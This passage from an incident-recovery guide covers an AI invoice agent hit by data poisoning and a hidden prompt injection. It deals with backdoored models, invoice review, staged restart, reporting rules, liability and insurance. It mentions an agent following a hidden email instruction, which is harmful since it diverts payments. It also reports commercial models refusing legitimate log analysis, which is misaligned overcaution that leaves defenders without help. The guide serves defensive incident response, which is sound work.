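Correcting a poisoned record is quick, but its copies take longer to find. A false account number may have reached the agent's notes, a weekly summary and a payment proposal awaiting approval. Many systems also keep embeddings, numerical versions of documents that help software search by meaning, and these can remain after someone corrects or deletes the original. CoSAI recommends rebuilding them after removing the bad data. The provenance record for each note makes copies much quicker to find.

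Repairing a backdoored model is harder, because more training on good examples may leave the backdoor in place. The invoice firm can retrain from a version that predates the bad data, if it kept one and knows which examples to leave out. Otherwise it needs a different model. Replacing a model can take weeks, so the firm should keep a second one that has already passed its replay tests. Until the replacement is ready, clerks and conventional matching software can handle the urgent invoices.

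### Reviewing 1,200 invoices

The corrupted workflow ran for three days, during which the firm handled 400 invoices a day, or 1,200 in total. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 200 person-hours. Five clerks working eight hours a day would need five days, and a bank is less likely to recover stolen money the longer thieves have to move it on.

The firm should therefore begin with suppliers whose bank details changed recently. If they account for 3% of the invoices, one clerk can check all 36 in six hours. The firm would normally expect about nine such invoices in three days, so 36 would be suspicious. If each was for the average amount, the daily cap would have let through at most 24 and held the rest for managers.

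The clerk has to take the list from the history of changes, not from the current records. Even a correct list can miss several kinds of harm:

- an overpayment or duplicate payment to a supplier whose account never changed
- a payment to an account that does not match the supplier's record at all
- a changed phone number that prepares for a later fraud
- actions other than payments, such as emails that sent customer data to a stranger

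Software can check for some of these in minutes by comparing all 1,200 payments with the approved orders and with a copy of the supplier accounts from before the incident. It should also list every email the agents sent and every record they changed. Reviewing a random sample of 149 of the remaining 1,164 invoices, as in a staged release, would take about 25 hours. The sample would probably reveal a common fault, but if only one of those payments had been diverted, it would have only about a 13% chance of including it. If the firm has evidence of theft, it should complete the full review after the urgent cases.

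AI can speed up log analysis after an incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

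CoSAI warns that attackers can also target AI analysis tools. A log of what an invoice agent read may contain the hidden instruction that misled the agent, so the model used to analyze the log should have no access to live systems.

### Restarting

Before the rebuilt system handles real money, engineers should try to reproduce the original attack on a test copy. CoSAI recommends this, along with a gradual return to service, extra monitoring and approval from senior managers at the main stages.

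The invoice firm could first let the agent propose payments while clerks send them, then let it pay 5% of invoices itself, and raise that share under the same conditions as for any staged release. The backlog needs a separate daily limit, because up to 1,200 invoices would be waiting after a three-day halt and the agent could process them faster than anyone could check. Clearing 100 a day on top of the usual 400 would take 12 working days, so staff should pay the oldest and most urgent first.

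### Reporting deadlines

The firm should call its bank first, because the bank may be able to stop or recall payments. Legal deadlines may start running the same day. CoSAI advises firms to get legal help because legal duties differ by country and industry.

The main European reporting rules are in NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that works through national laws, and DORA, a regulation for the financial sector. GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, also applies if an incident exposed or altered personal data. In the United States, a 2023 SEC rule requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

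| Rule | Whom it binds | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, transport, health and some manufacturing | Early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of it; final report a month after that notice |
| DORA | Banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Update within 72 hours of the first report; final report within a month of the latest update |
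| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Affected people without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| SEC rule | Companies that file public reports with the SEC | Within four business days of deciding that the incident is material | An amendment when missing details become available |

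The SEC's deadline for disclosure runs from when a company decides that an incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident, but the company must decide without unreasonable delay. If it decides on a Wednesday, the disclosure is normally due the following Tuesday.

The invoice firm's full review takes five days, so its first reports would be due before it knew the total loss. An early report should separate what the firm has confirmed from what it suspects. LiteLLM published updates throughout 21 October and later found that some were wrong. It left them online and added a link to the corrected account, which is a good model for a firm's public statements.

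### Duties on the firm and on its AI supplier

A firm covered by these rules has to report an incident even if its supplier caused it. The supplier may have to report separately, for instance if it is a cloud provider under NIS2. DORA requires financial firms' technology contracts to oblige the supplier to help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand. Other firms can ask their suppliers for the same clause.

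Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names data poisoning as one of the attacks to address. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is responsible for meeting this requirement. The requirement does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

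The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's credit but not paying suppliers' invoices. A lender that develops its own credit model would be both provider and user, so it would have to meet both sets of duties.

CoSAI proposes that model and agent developers secure the model and the machines that run it, while the firm that uses the model or agent controls prompts, filters inputs and outputs, and detects incidents. This guidance isn't legally binding, so the contract has to specify who does what.

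### Who bears the loss

Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over the previous year and exclude indirect losses. If the invoice firm pays its orchestration vendor €60,000 a year and loses €3 million, it could recover at most 2% of the loss under such a clause. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, so a firm harmed by a malicious free package will seldom have anyone to claim against. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit for security failures, but terms requiring prompt notice of a breach and access to logs are easier to obtain and may be worth more.

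Insurance is less settled. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) warns that autonomous agents create insurance exposure and describes liability questions as unresolved. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, made new optional exclusions for generative AI available to US insurers. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover other people's claims for injury or damage and would not normally reimburse a diverted invoice payment anyway.

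The stolen money is more likely to fall under a crime policy or the fraud section of a cyber policy. Many policies distinguish between a thief who breaks into a system and one who tricks an employee into paying, and they often set a lower limit for trickery. An agent that follows a hidden instruction in an email doesn't clearly fit either category. If the insurer applied a €100,000 limit for trickery, the invoice firm could recover most of a €60,000 loss, less its deductible, but only about 3% of a €3 million loss.

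The firm should get a written answer from its insurer about that case before renewing the policy. It should also check how soon it must report a loss and whether it must use investigators the insurer has approved, since it could have to pay for any others it hires on the first night.
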